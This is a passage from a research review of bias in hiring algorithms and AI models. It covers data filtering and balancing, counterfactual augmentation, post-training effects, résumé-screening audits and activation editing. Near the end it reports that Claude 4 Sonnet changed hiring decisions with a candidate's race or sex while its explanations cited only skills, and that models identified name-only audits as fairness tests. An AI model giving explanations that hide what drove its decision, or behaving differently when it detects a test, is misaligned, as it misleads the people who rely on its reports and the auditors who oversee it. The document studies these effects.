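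Hedden and Raghavan find the objection that monoculture wastes information more convincing. Different algorithms make different mistakes, so one may give a high score to a good candidate whom another underrates. They simulated firms choosing among 1,000 candidates using imperfect estimates of each person's ability. Firms with separate estimates made better hires overall than firms that shared a single estimate of the same quality. A shared algorithm that averaged all the separate estimates did best, but in practice it might require every firm to assess the candidates anyway. The benefit of variety also shrinks when the algorithms make similar mistakes, as they may if trained on overlapping data.

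The objection they consider perhaps the most compelling is that an employer that always hires whoever looks best now will not learn whether the people it passed over would have done better. This also happened in the experiments where participants formed stereotypes about invented groups. In a simulation with 100 workers and 200 rounds of hiring, firms that started with separate information made better choices over time than firms that all started with the same, equally limited information. Pooling all the firms' information led to even better hires.

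Pymetrics's way of choosing training examples could make this problem worse. Its models learned from employees whom an employer had rated highly. Applicants who played differently from these employees were less likely to be hired, and so less likely to become examples for the next model.

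## Filtering and balancing web data for image and language models

Pymetrics could check its models against players who had stated their race and sex, but developers of language models and image generators usually lack this information. Their models acquire most of their abilities in pre-training, a first round of training on huge amounts of text or captioned pictures from the web, which seldom come with a record of who wrote the text or who is pictured.

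### Why web data is harder to correct than a table

Kamiran and Calders' reweighting formula requires each person's group and label. These are two columns in a table of job applicants, but a web page has neither. A language model learns by predicting words from the words around them, so every word serves as a label, and nobody can list in advance all the links between words and groups that might cause harm.

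Size is another obstacle. C4, a collection of English web text used to train several language models, has 365 million documents, which would take one person more than 11 years to check at one second each. Developers therefore use programs to guess which group a text or picture concerns, and the programs' mistakes carry over into the corrected data. Guessing which group a page's author belongs to is harder still. Dodge, Sap and colleagues considered it infeasible and ethically questionable, so they looked at dialect instead in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021).

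Bias can also lie in what a group appears with, and not only in how often it appears. Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, measure the two separately:

representation bias = largest gap between a group's target share and its actual share

association bias = largest gap between P(label | in the group) and P(label | not in the group)

If a dataset has 500 pictures of men and 500 of women, and the target is half each, its representation bias is zero. But if 50 of the men and 5 of the women are pilots, its association bias is 10% − 1% = 9 percentage points. An image generator trained on these pictures could draw as many women as men overall and still draw nearly every pilot as a man.

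### Filters that remove more than intended

The simplest way to change web data is to delete unwanted parts. C4's creators started with an April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They dropped very short pages, pages that didn't seem to be in English, and pages containing any word on a list of "bad" words. The list was originally compiled to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. It includes "sex", so a page of medical advice that used the word once would be excluded.

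Dodge and colleagues rebuilt the collection without the word list to see which pages the list had removed. They sorted the pages by variety of English, using a program trained on tweets and US census data.

| Variety of English | Share of pages removed by the word list | Share of the finished collection |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 0.09% |
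| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

In a sample of 100,000 removed pages, only 31% belonged to clusters that were largely sexual. Other clusters concerned science, medicine, law and politics. Of the identity mentions the researchers checked, those of sexual orientation were the most likely to be removed. The researchers read a sample of 50 removed pages mentioning "lesbian" or "gay" and found that 22% and 36%, respectively, were neither offensive nor sexual.

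The word list was not the main reason C4 has so little African American English. If the list removed 42% of those pages and the remaining ones make up 0.07% of the collection, their share without the list would have been only about 0.11%. The program may also misclassify web pages, since it was trained on tweets. The list still reduced that share, and Dodge and colleagues advise against using such lists at all.

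Choosing which websites to include is another way to filter data. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally charged words near "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% near "Arab". The gap was 4.5 percentage points in New York Times articles and zero in Al Jazeera articles. A model trained on C4 showed a similar preference when it had to choose between the two groups in questions such as who was a bad driver. Using more text from some sites might reduce this bias, but the researchers didn't test that, and they doubted that it could control many biases at once.

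### How OpenAI's filter removed women

A filter applied to whole items instead of single words can also create bias. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company removed violent and sexual pictures from the hundreds of millions it used to train an image generator. Staff defined each category, collected a few hundred examples and trained a classifier on them. They then had people label the pictures that the classifier was likely to get wrong, and retrained it. They set a cautious threshold to miss as little as possible. The filter removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed pictures were harmless.

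To test the filter, OpenAI trained two copies of an earlier image generator, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the first produced more men than women, and the second produced almost only men. The filter had cut the number of captions containing "woman" by 14% and those containing "man" by 6%. OpenAI suggested two causes, which it repeated in its *DALL·E 3 System Card*: web images may sexualise women more often than men, and the classifier may have learned a bias.

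OpenAI corrected this by reweighting the pictures that remained. It trained another classifier to guess whether a picture came from the full dataset or the filtered one, and gave each picture the weight:

w = P(full | picture) / P(filtered | picture)

Suppose the full data has 100 pictures of chief executives, 70 of them men and 30 women, and the filter removes 7 of the men and 12 of the women. Women's share falls from 30% to 18/81, or 22.2%. Giving each remaining picture of a woman a weight of 30/22.2, or 1.35, and each picture of a man a weight of 70/77.8, or 0.90, brings women's weighted share back to 30%.

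The classifier has to be fairly crude for this to work. If it learned the filter's exact rule, it would give every surviving picture the same weight, because they all passed the filter. OpenAI therefore used a simple model that recognised only broad categories.

After reweighting, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were each within about 1% of their original values, and the generator's pictures looked much more like those of the unfiltered model. Reweighting undid the harm the filter had caused, but it didn't address the imbalance already in the data. In the example, 70% of the chief executives are still men.

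### Balancing labels that leave other clues

Balancing goes further than OpenAI's approach, because it aims for a chosen proportion instead of the original one. In the pilot example, a developer could delete 45 of the 50 pictures of male pilots, and 45 pictures of women who aren't pilots to keep the totals equal. That leaves 455 men and 455 women, with 5 pilots in each group, so both kinds of bias are zero. The dataset keeps 91% of its pictures, but only 10 of the 55 pilots, so the model may become worse at recognising pilots.

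An early test found that balancing a dataset by gender was not enough to remove bias. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) trained models to name the objects in the COCO photo dataset and the actions in another, imSitu. They then deleted pictures until each object or action appeared about equally often with men and women.

To measure the effect, they trained a second program to predict the sex of the person in a picture from the labels alone. If the labels contain no information about sex, it should be right 50% of the time. They did the same with the first model's outputs. A model amplifies bias if sex can be predicted better from its outputs than from equally accurate human labels. To match the model's accuracy, the researchers added random errors to the human labels.

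| | COCO, original | COCO, balanced | imSitu, original | imSitu, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training pictures | 22,826 | 6,156 | 24,301 | 14,684 |
| Sex guessed correctly from human labels | 67.7% | 53.2% | 68.3% | 54.0% |
| Sex guessed correctly from model outputs | 70.5% | 63.2% | 76.9% | 74.8% |
| Amplification, in percentage points | 9.9 | 10.4 | 20.5 | 21.6 |
| Model's average precision | 58.2% | 48.2% | 41.0% | 34.6% |

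Balancing removed most of the clues from the labels, but the models amplified bias as much as before. They also became much less accurate, largely because they were trained on fewer pictures. Some of the amplification may come from how it was measured, since the guessing program received the models' detailed scores but only yes-or-no human labels. That would affect the original and balanced data alike, so it doesn't explain why balancing didn't reduce the amplification.

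Wang and colleagues suggest that the models relied on unlabelled features. For example, a dataset may show equal numbers of men and women cooking, often with children in the kitchen. A model may then learn to associate children with cooking. If children appear more often with women in the dataset as a whole, the model will predict "cooking" too often for women. The researchers had more success with a change to the training procedure, which penalised the model for keeping information about sex. This cut amplification by 53–67% and reduced accuracy by only 1.2 to 2.2 points.

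### Balancing a billion captioned pictures

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tested balancing on a much larger scale with CLIP, a type of model that learns to match pictures with captions and is used in many image-search and image-generation systems. They trained more than 150 models, most on a billion captioned pictures each. They used programs to guess the sex and occupation of the people shown, from both the picture and the caption. An algorithm then gave every picture a probability of being kept, chosen so that men and women would be equally common and neither would be linked to any occupation. It discarded about 10% of the data.

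Balancing reduced both kinds of bias without removing either. The models were less likely to choose "man" over "woman" for pictures that gave no clue to sex, and they linked occupations less strongly to one sex. They could still tell men from women as well as before, so the bias did not fall simply because they had lost that ability. More training on unbalanced data did not help, and it strengthened the link between sex and occupation.

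The researchers also tried to address the problem of the children in the kitchen. They used a language model to list things associated with various occupations, such as briefcases and computers, and removed the links between those things and sex as well. This further reduced the models' general bias toward one sex but weakened the correction for occupations, probably because the algorithm had too many conditions to satisfy at once.

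Balancing mostly removed pictures of people, so the models got better at classifying objects but worse at matching captions to pictures, a task that often involves pictures of people. This loss disappeared in a later comparison of two models with a newer design, for which the researchers first discarded pictures whose captions fitted badly. The table gives the results. In the bias tests, the researchers gave each model pictures of a man and a woman and asked it to choose which one had a given occupation. The bias figure in the table is the difference between how often the model chose each sex, for the occupation where that difference was largest.

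| Test | Unbalanced data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation bias, FairFace photographs | 38.8 points | 29.9 points |
| Occupation bias, UTKFace photographs | 38.2 points | 33.7 points |
| Occupation bias, MIAP photographs | 28.4 points | 20.5 points |
| Correct caption among the top five | 86.0% | 87.1% |
| Objects classified correctly | 77.0% | 77.5% |

A gap of 38.8 points means that the model chose one sex about 69% of the time and the other 31%. With balanced data the split was 65% to 35%, which is an improvement but still far from even. The gains in quality are small enough that they could be due to chance, since there was only one model of each kind. Still, they suggest that balancing need not make a model worse if the developer has plenty of good data.

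### Bigger models and cleaner data

In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 public models of the same general type as CLIP to see whether larger models overcome such biases without balancing. In one test, the models classified celebrities as blond or not, which is harder for men because blond men are rare in the data. In another, unrelated to people, they classified cars as city or country types when the background and a nearby object, such as a cow, suggested the wrong answer. Each model's score was its accuracy on the group it did worst on.

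Larger models were clearly better at recognising objects in general, with a correlation of 0.68 between size and accuracy. The correlation fell to 0.48 on the hair test and 0.05 on the car test. When the researchers compared models that differed only in size, the larger one averaged 4.2 points worse on the car test. But it did better in 12 of those comparisons and worse in 13, so size seems to have made no reliable difference. The amount of training data mattered more consistently, with correlations of 0.57 and 0.41 on the two bias tests.

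Sarridis and colleagues also report that carefully selected data raised the score on the car test by up to 25 points. Models trained on a filtered dataset averaged 78.7%, while models trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size averaged 54.1%. The researchers attribute the gap to the selection alone, but the two averages cover different kinds of models. For another pair of datasets, both drawn from the same source, models trained on the filtered and unfiltered versions both averaged 62.0% on the car test. On the hair test, models trained on the filtered version averaged 81.1%, compared with 52.7% for the unfiltered version.

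The case for cleaner data is therefore good but uneven, and it doesn't extend to demographic balancing, which the study didn't test. The filters mostly chose pictures whose captions described them well. Such a filter could keep a set of pictures in which every pilot is male, as long as the captions were accurate.

### Swapping the words

Counterfactual data augmentation keeps the original sentences and adds altered copies. A developer lists word pairs, such as "he" and "she" or "father" and "mother", and a program replaces each word with the other in its pair. For example, it copies "The nurse finished her shift" as "The nurse finished his shift". The combined training data then mentions nurses equally often with each pronoun. Unlike balancing, this method doesn't require deleting text or guessing about who wrote it.

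However, the program swaps words without understanding the sentence. "King Henry VIII had six wives" becomes "Queen Henry VIII had six husbands". "She took her coat" can become "He took him coat", because "her" corresponds to both "his" and "him". Languages with grammatical gender are harder still. The program must change all three words to turn the Spanish for "the tired nurse" from masculine ("el enfermero cansado") to feminine ("la enfermera cansada"). Training on many such mistakes can make a model worse at language.

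Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, tried to avoid this damage. After swapping the words, they used a larger language model to rewrite each sentence more naturally and add some context. They then ran the results through the smaller model they wanted to correct, dropped the 30% for which that model's uncertainty about the meaning was highest, and trained it on the rest.

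The stereotype score in the table is the percentage of test items on which the model ranked a stereotyped sentence above its opposite, so 50 is neutral. The language score is the percentage on which it ranked a meaningful sentence above a meaningless one.

| Model and training | Stereotype score | Language score |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, uncorrected | 60.0 | 79.9 |
| BERT, plain swaps | 58.6 | 68.4 |
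| BERT, rewritten swaps | 57.8 | 78.7 |
| GPT-2, uncorrected | 63.2 | 77.5 |
| GPT-2, plain swaps | 57.3 | 69.6 |
| GPT-2, rewritten swaps | 56.1 | 75.3 |

Rewriting recovered most of the lost language ability, but it reduced bias only slightly more than plain swapping did. On a second test of stereotypes, plain swaps brought GPT-2 a little closer to neutral than rewritten ones. The larger model might also add its own stereotypes while filling in context, for instance by giving the male nurse an ambition to become a doctor. The experiment covered only two genders and small models, the largest with about a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

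Larger models can overcorrect when trained on counterfactual sentences, which *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used as a baseline for its own method. On one test of gender stereotypes, where 50 is neutral, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 went from 60.3 to 40.1, so it ended up favouring the opposites of stereotypes about as strongly as it had favoured the stereotypes. This may have happened because this version of the method trained the model only on sentences that contradicted stereotypes, instead of on matched pairs. A developer who wants a neutral model should therefore keep both halves of each pair and check for bias in both directions.

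### Whether a correction survives later training

Before people use a pre-trained model, developers usually train it further, often by fine-tuning, which means continuing the training on a smaller dataset for a particular purpose. A correction made during pre-training is of little use if this later training erases it.

In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) reduced the association between pronouns and occupations in RoBERTa, a language model widely used at the time. They then fine-tuned it to identify people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies. The correction had almost no effect on the result. The model was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography used "he" as one whose biography used "she". A version with no pre-training had a similar pattern of errors across occupations, which suggests that most of the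 bias came from the biographies.

When Steed and colleagues gave each occupation equal numbers of "he" and "she" biographies, the pre-trained model's errors barely changed. The words around the pronouns still differed between the "he" and "she" biographies.

This study is weaker evidence about pre-training data than its title suggests, because the researchers altered the finished model's internal numbers, not the text it had learned from. Such repairs can be superficial. In *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) examined a similar repair to CLIP, in which the 100 most revealing of the 512 numbers that represent a face were replaced. A simple classifier could still tell the person's sex 94% of the time, compared with 95% before. An earlier paper, *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020), also reported a more hopeful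 result, that the benefit of correcting a model through an extra round of training could carry over when the model was fine-tuned for another task.

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tested the effect of training order by switching between balanced and unbalanced data partway through. How often a model favoured one sex in general depended mainly on the data it saw last, even if that was only the final 10% of training. A late correction therefore works well for this bias, but a short period of unbalanced training can also undo an early correction. The link between sex and occupation changed gradually and depended on how much of the training used balanced data, whether that came first or last, so the researchers recommend balancing from the start.

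People now often adapt a model by writing instructions in a prompt. This leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so any bias from earlier training is more likely to survive. In *Bias after Prompting* (2025), researchers at Apple found that models' original biases correlated strongly with their biases after prompting. For gender, the correlation was at least 0.94 in a test of working out whom a pronoun refers to. Prompts that asked for less biased answers did not help consistently. This suggests that pre-training matters more than Steed's results imply, although a correlation doesn't prove that correcting the pre-training data would correct the answers.

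Liu and colleagues come closer to testing a correction on larger models. They trained a small set of additional parameters to reduce stereotypes in the base versions of Llama 3 and the 7-billion-parameter Mistral. The correction still worked when they added these parameters to versions already trained to follow instructions, which suggests that the two versions store such stereotypes in similar ways. But they added the correction after the instruction training, so their result doesn't show that it would have survived that training.

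### What nobody has tested on the largest models

None of these experiments compares two leading models that differ only in whether their pre-training data was balanced. The CLIP models that Alabdulmohsin and colleagues balanced had at most about 100 million parameters for images and as many for text. Sarridis and colleagues compared existing models of up to 3.6 billion parameters without changing their data. The word-swapping tests used models of up to 8 billion parameters, but only in training after pre-training. Today's leading models are far larger, and training one twice to measure the effect of balancing would be extremely expensive.

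Most of the tests concern gender, treated as two categories, and most of the text is in English. Balancing for sex, race, age and disability together would impose many more conditions on the data, and even adding conditions about briefcases and computers made the correction for occupations less effective.

Researchers could answer part of the question more cheaply by training pairs of models at several sizes, one of each pair on balanced data and the other on unbalanced data, and giving both the same post-training, the later training that shapes how a model responds to users. If the difference in bias between the paired models shrank steadily as the models grew, balancing the pre-training data of the largest ones would probably not be worth the cost.

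## Language models that judge job applicants

Employers now ask general-purpose language models to read résumés and choose whom to interview. Most recent audits find that these models have a small preference for women and either no racial preference or a small one for black candidates, whereas older research would suggest a preference for white men. Disabled and older applicants tend to fare worse. The results also depend heavily on how auditors pose the question.

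*Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) describes a 2024 study that produced one of the best-known older results. The researchers put names typical of black or white men or women on 554 résumés and used three language models to measure how closely each résumé matched a job description. The models favored white names in 85.1% of the tests and black names in 8.6%. These figures are shares of tests, so they don't show how large the advantage was. The white names were also about five and a half times as common as the black men's names in a large collection of text, so familiarity may explain some of the gap. The models scored the similarity of two texts, which is a different task from deciding whom to interview.

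### Twenty-nine models and three stated traits

In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) tested 29 models on 177 occupations that cover nearly half of US employment. They built each candidate's résumé from public labour-market data on education, experience, grades and skills. They made eight versions of each résumé, one for every combination of male or female, black or white, and disabled or not. A block near the top stated all three traits, so the model didn't have to infer them from a name. Each model had to pick one candidate from each of 70,800 pairs, shown in random order.

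The two candidates also differed in qualifications, so the researchers used a regression to separate the effects:

ln(odds of choosing one candidate over the other) = Σ β × (difference in each trait) + Σ δ × (difference in each qualification)

They also controlled for the order of the candidates. For the 20 post-trained models, β for being a woman was 0.119. Since e^0.119 is 1.13, a model choosing between a man and a woman with identical qualifications would pick the woman 13% more often than the man, or about 53 times in 100.

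| | Positive responses from human employers | Choices by post-trained models | Models' choices between 100 identical pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | 4% more | 13% more | 53 to 47 |
| Black candidates, compared with white | 32% fewer | 8% more | 52 to 48 |
| Disabled candidates, compared with non-disabled | 41% fewer | 6% fewer | 48 to 52 |

All 20 post-trained models favoured women and 18 favoured black candidates. The effect of disability varied more, and some models favoured disabled candidates.

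The human figures come from a meta-analysis of 169 experiments, in several countries, in which researchers sent invented applications to employers. Other studies found smaller gaps. In the large American experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, black applicants received about 9% fewer responses. The models' preference for black applicants is about as large. In another American study, disabled applicants received 26% fewer expressions of interest. The comparison between models and employers is rough, because employers in these experiments don't have to choose between two applicants, and they usually infer race from a name.

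The models' preferences affect a candidate's odds less than qualifications do. One more year of work experience raised the odds by 69%. The preferences matter most when candidates are otherwise close or a résumé contains little other information. Among candidates with no work experience, the penalty for disability was larger (11% instead of 7%), but women's advantage was smaller (10% instead of 15%).

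### Before and after post-training

Wang and colleagues compared ten post-trained models with the pre-trained models they were built from to find where these preferences came from. All three effects were larger in the post-trained models. The table converts the study's coefficients into odds and into the number of years of education that would have the same effect on the model's choice.

| | Effect on odds, before | Effect on odds, after | In years of education, before | In years of education, after |
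|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being a woman | +2.6% | +13.5% | +1.2 | +1.3 |
| Being black | +1.9% | +10.1% | +0.9 | +1.0 |
| Being disabled | −3.4% | −8.3% | −1.6 | −0.9 |

The study reports that the underlying coefficients grew by 396% for women, 413% for black candidates and 152% for disabled candidates. These percentages are large partly because the starting values were tiny. The pre-trained models chose almost at random, and little on the résumé affected their choices. Post-training made them respond to the whole résumé, and the weight they gave to qualifications rose by 235–352%.

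After post-training, sex and race counted for slightly more relative to qualifications, and disability for less, whichever of the five recorded qualifications is used for the comparison. But a disabled candidate loses to an equally qualified rival more often after post-training than before.

The comparison is good evidence that post-training as a whole caused the change, because the models in each pair share the same design and nearly everything else. It can't show which part was responsible. In post-training, developers typically train a model to imitate good answers (supervised fine-tuning), then to produce answers that people prefer, and often to solve problems with checkable solutions.

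Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, ran a similar comparison on ten other pairs of models, but signalled race and sex through names and age through graduation dates. Post-training raised the selection rate of black candidates by 1.5 percentage points and of women by 1.1. The average shifts in the first study were not far from these, at about 1.9 and 2.5 points on the same scale. However, leaving out two unusual models almost eliminated the racial shift in the second study, and leaving out one other model halved the shift for women.

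The change for older applicants was more consistent. Post-training lowered the selection rate of people over 45, relative to people under 35, by an average of 3.6 points, with a drop in eight of the ten models. For one model, Olmo 3, Bone and colleagues could test the versions that its developer had saved between stages. The penalty for age was 5 points before post-training, 10 points after supervised fine-tuning and 9 points at the end of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning also improved the model's use of qualifications more than any other stage did, so skipping it would make the model worse at selecting applicants.

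Post-training also made different developers' models agree more. Bone and colleagues counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models preferred the rival candidate more than half the time. Post-training raised the share of excluded candidates from 5.6% to 17.3%. Most of the extra agreement concerned qualifications, but the post-trained models excluded 20.1% of older candidates and 14.5% of younger ones. Algorithmic monoculture can therefore arise even when employers buy from different companies.

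### What the training data can explain

Wang and colleagues suspected that disability fared worst because post-training data contain less about it. They could examine this only for Olmo 3, the one model family in their study with fully public training data. They used other language models to classify 110,295 fine-tuning examples about safety, and checked samples of the results by hand.

Disability appeared in 4.6% of these examples, race in 5.1% and gender in 5.8%. The gap was wider among examples about how people perceive or treat a group, where disability appeared 33% less often than race and 22% less often than gender. Among examples with arguments for a group's equal standing, disability appeared 40% less often than race and 34% less often than gender.

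The researchers also measured how far changing one trait on a résumé pushed the model's internal calculations towards choosing that candidate, before and after post-training. Averaged over the whole network, the push increased most for race, less for gender and least for disability. At the final step, the push turned against disabled candidates.

This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it. Three groups can be ranked in six ways, so two rankings would match by chance one time in six. Across all the models, women gained more than black candidates, although the Olmo examples discussed the treatment of race more often than that of gender. The safety examples are only about 5% of Olmo's fine-tuning data, and a habit learned from the other 95% could matter more. The pre-trained models penalised disability before they had seen any of these examples.

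Adding training examples about disability is a plausible remedy, but there is no direct evidence for it because nobody has retrained a model on rebalanced data to see whether the penalty shrinks. Olmo's data are public, so researchers could fine-tune one copy of the pre-trained model on the original examples and another on a set with more examples about disability, then give both the same hiring test.

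### Why audits disagree

Results may conflict partly because models have changed. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models pairs of profiles that differed only by name and prompted them for a yes or no on each profile. GPT-3.5, from 2023, produced a yes 2.1 percentage points more often for white names than for black names, and 1.9 points more often for men than for women. Every later model had either no significant racial gap or a gap of up to 3 points in favour of black names. Most of the later models also favoured women.

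But the panel included only one model from 2023, and other audits of GPT-3.5 reached different conclusions. In VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), An and colleagues describe asking GPT-3.5 and four other models to score about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100. Compared with white men, GPT-3.5 scored black women 0.38 points higher, white women 0.22 higher and black men 0.30 lower. If an employer advanced everyone who scored at least 80, these differences would change a group's chances of advancing by less than 2 percentage points. In *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* (2024), which gave GPT-3.5 names from eight groups to choose from, the model preferred white women in 28 of 40 occupations. The same family of models favoured men in one audit and women in two others, so a model's age can't be the whole explanation.

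Results also depend on whether the documents state a trait or only suggest it through a name. Rozado (2026), in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, asked 20 models to choose between a man and a woman for benefits such as a promotion, a mortgage or a university place. Rozado presented each pair of documents twice, swapping the sexes the second time. The models chose the woman 56.4% of the time when the documents stated each person's sex, and 54.1% when only the names indicated it. A much smaller preference against white candidates disappeared when Rozado removed the stated ethnicity and left the names. Wang and colleagues stated every trait, which may help explain why they found such consistent effects.

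Forcing a model to choose between candidates can create an apparent gap between groups. *Beyond the Name* (2026) tested nine models on pairs of résumés with different cultural markers. When the models had to pick one, they overwhelmingly chose whichever came first, and one comparison gave a selection ratio of 0.39, which looks like severe adverse impact. When they could declare a tie, seven of the nine did so at least 94% of the time, and the apparent impact disappeared. In Rozado's test, too, the first person listed won 57.2% of the time, a slightly larger advantage than being a woman. The 29-model study also forced a choice, but it randomised the order and found no significant effect of position, so position bias probably doesn't explain its results.

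Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in each of three formats: rating applications one at a time, answering yes or no, and ranking four candidates with ties allowed. Only the names differed between groups. None of the 36 planned comparisons, which covered hiring, lending and medical triage, showed a significant difference after correction for multiple tests. In the rankings, the advantage of being listed first was about as large as any demographic effect, and possibly larger.

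When the four applications were identical apart from the names, the models ranked them equal every time. When asked later what the request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They also ranked applications equal when only a hobby differed, so the ties don't prove that the models were hiding a preference. But an audit that changes only the names can't detect a hidden preference. The researchers therefore relied on rankings in which the candidates' qualifications also varied, which the models described as a bias test only 2% of the time.

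As in the pymetrics data, an overall average can hide differences between jobs. *Who Gets the Callback?* (2025) gave several mid-sized open models 332,044 Indian job advertisements and asked them to choose between an equally qualified man and woman. The models tended to pick men for construction jobs and women for personal care jobs.

Together, the audits suggest a modest preference for women in many models and a weaker, less consistent one for black candidates. An's finding about black men is an exception, and neither the format nor the models' age clearly explains it. Fewer studies cover disability and age. None of these audits covers the strongest models available at the end of 2026, so an employer using one of those models would have to test it with the employer's own instructions and job descriptions.

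### Telling a model to be fair

The easiest remedy is to instruct the model in the prompt not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested four such instructions, from a brief reminder of the law to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles. With a simple prompt and a résumé, the instructions reduced the gaps in interview rates to nearly zero.

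The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With the same instructions in place, one model's gap in favour of black candidates grew from 2 to 11 percentage points. Across the models and settings, gaps reached 12 points, always in favour of black candidates or women. Removing phrases about diversity from the company's description made little difference.

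Asking three leading models to reason before answering eliminated the bias in one setting, but the bias returned when the prompt said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the researchers changed the candidate's apparent race or sex. Its explanations mentioned skills and experience but never race or sex, so a recruiter reading them would not have seen the bias.

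These results also limit what can be concluded from the audits that found little bias. Vohra and Ravikiran used short, plain prompts, and Karvonen and Marks also found little bias with prompts of that kind.

Employers can also hide names and stated traits from the model, as Rozado recommends. The model then can't respond to them directly, but it can still respond to details that correlate with them. When Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added membership of a college's alumni network, models favoured candidates linked to historically black colleges over those linked to mostly white ones. Averaging a model's answers over different orders of the candidates is a simpler fix, and should remove most of the advantage of being listed first.

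### Editing a model's internal representations

Karvonen and Marks had more success with changes inside the model. As a language model reads, it represents the text as long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers recorded the average activations for texts about black people and for texts about white people, and took the difference between the two averages as a "direction" that stands for race. They did the same for gender. While the model was reading a résumé, they then adjusted its activations:

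v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v is the list of activations, u is the direction for race or gender, v·u measures how far v lies along u, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along u. If one group averages 2 along the race direction and the other averages 6, the edit sets every applicant's value along that direction to 4 and leaves the rest of v unchanged. The researchers applied the edit to every word at every layer of the network.

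The edit brought the gaps below 2.5 percentage points in every setting, and usually below 1. It also reduced the gaps on the résumés that revealed race only through a college, although the researchers had derived the directions from a separate set of invented examples. Scores on a standard test of general knowledge fell by about 1 percentage point or less for three of the four models, and by 3.7 for the fourth.

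This approach needs access to the model's internal numbers, so an employer that rents a closed model can't use it unless the developer offers it. The researchers tested it only on two racial groups and two sexes, not on age or disability, where the evidence of harm to applicants is stronger. Disability may be harder to address because it covers many conditions, which the model might not represent along a single direction.

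Nobody has tested editing and better training data on the same model, so it is also unclear how they compare. Editing is much quicker to try and to undo. Retraining could help with traits for which nobody has found a suitable direction, and everyone who used the model would benefit without having to do anything.

### Overcorrection

A well-known case of overcorrection involved Google's Gemini chatbot. In February 2024 Google stopped it from generating images of people, after users found that it had drawn German soldiers of the Second World War and America's founding fathers as people of various races. Google explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people, but had failed to allow for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The tuning made sense for a request such as "a nurse", where the system might otherwise have drawn only white women.

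Something similar may have happened in hiring. An and colleagues suggest in VoxDev that developers' attempts to remove bias may have overcompensated for some biases and introduced others, and Gao and colleagues also think that post-training explains the reversal they found. The before-and-after comparisons are consistent with this, but they don't show that developers were trying to change hiring decisions. A preference could have spread from unrelated training, such as examples that teach a model to speak respectfully about minorities.

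### Is favouring a disadvantaged group a fault?

Gao and colleagues call a preference in either direction a failure of equal treatment. On this view, often called individual fairness, two people with the same qualifications should have the same chance, and a man rejected in favor of an equally qualified woman because of his sex has a legitimate complaint. Rozado contrasts this with group fairness, which holds that treating people differently can be justified if it makes outcomes more equal between groups.

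One argument for seeing the preference as a correction is that human employers still respond less often to black applicants, so a model that favors them could offset some of that gap. Another is that the same qualifications may indicate different levels of ability. If discrimination makes it harder for black workers to get good jobs, one who has five years' experience in such a job may be more able than a white worker with the same record. Wang and colleagues found that models do give more weight to the same experience and skills when the candidate is a woman or black, but they couldn't tell whether this reflects accurate beliefs about the candidates.

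However, the preference is a poor correction for human discrimination. In the human experiments, disabled applicants faced the largest penalty and women had a slight advantage, but the models give women the largest boost and disabled applicants a further penalty. The size of the preference also changes with the model, prompt wording and company description. An employer that wanted to help a disadvantaged group would need to decide which group, by how much and why, and be able to defend that decision to the people who lost out. Nobody made such a decision here, so even a supporter of group fairness has reason to regard the preference as a fault.

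Bias in language models doesn't mean employers should go back to human screening. Based on the figures in the 29-model study, a typical model's bias would hurt a disabled applicant far less than a typical employer's would. A model's bias is also easier to measure, because a company can give a model the same résumé a thousand times with one word changed, which it can't do with a recruiter.

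## Sharing methods, tests and documentation

A small company that wants a language model to read résumés probably employs nobody who knows how to measure bias. It would have to choose a fairness measure, write the tests and guess which faults to look for, even though other organisations have already done this work. Shared methods would save it effort and might stop it from repeating known mistakes, such as using health spending to measure how ill people are. Published evidence would also help outsiders, who otherwise have to take a vendor's word that its system is fair.

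### Software toolkits

Code is the easiest thing to reuse. IBM's AIF360 and Microsoft's Fairlearn are free toolkits that calculate fairness measures and apply correction methods. AIF360 includes Kamiran and Calders' reweighting, so a developer with a table of past applicants can calculate the weights in a few lines of code. The developer still has to decide which groups to compare, which measure matters and whether the labels are right. In the earlier example with 100 applicants, the toolkit would give hired women a weight of 1.5 whether or not the managers had been prejudiced.

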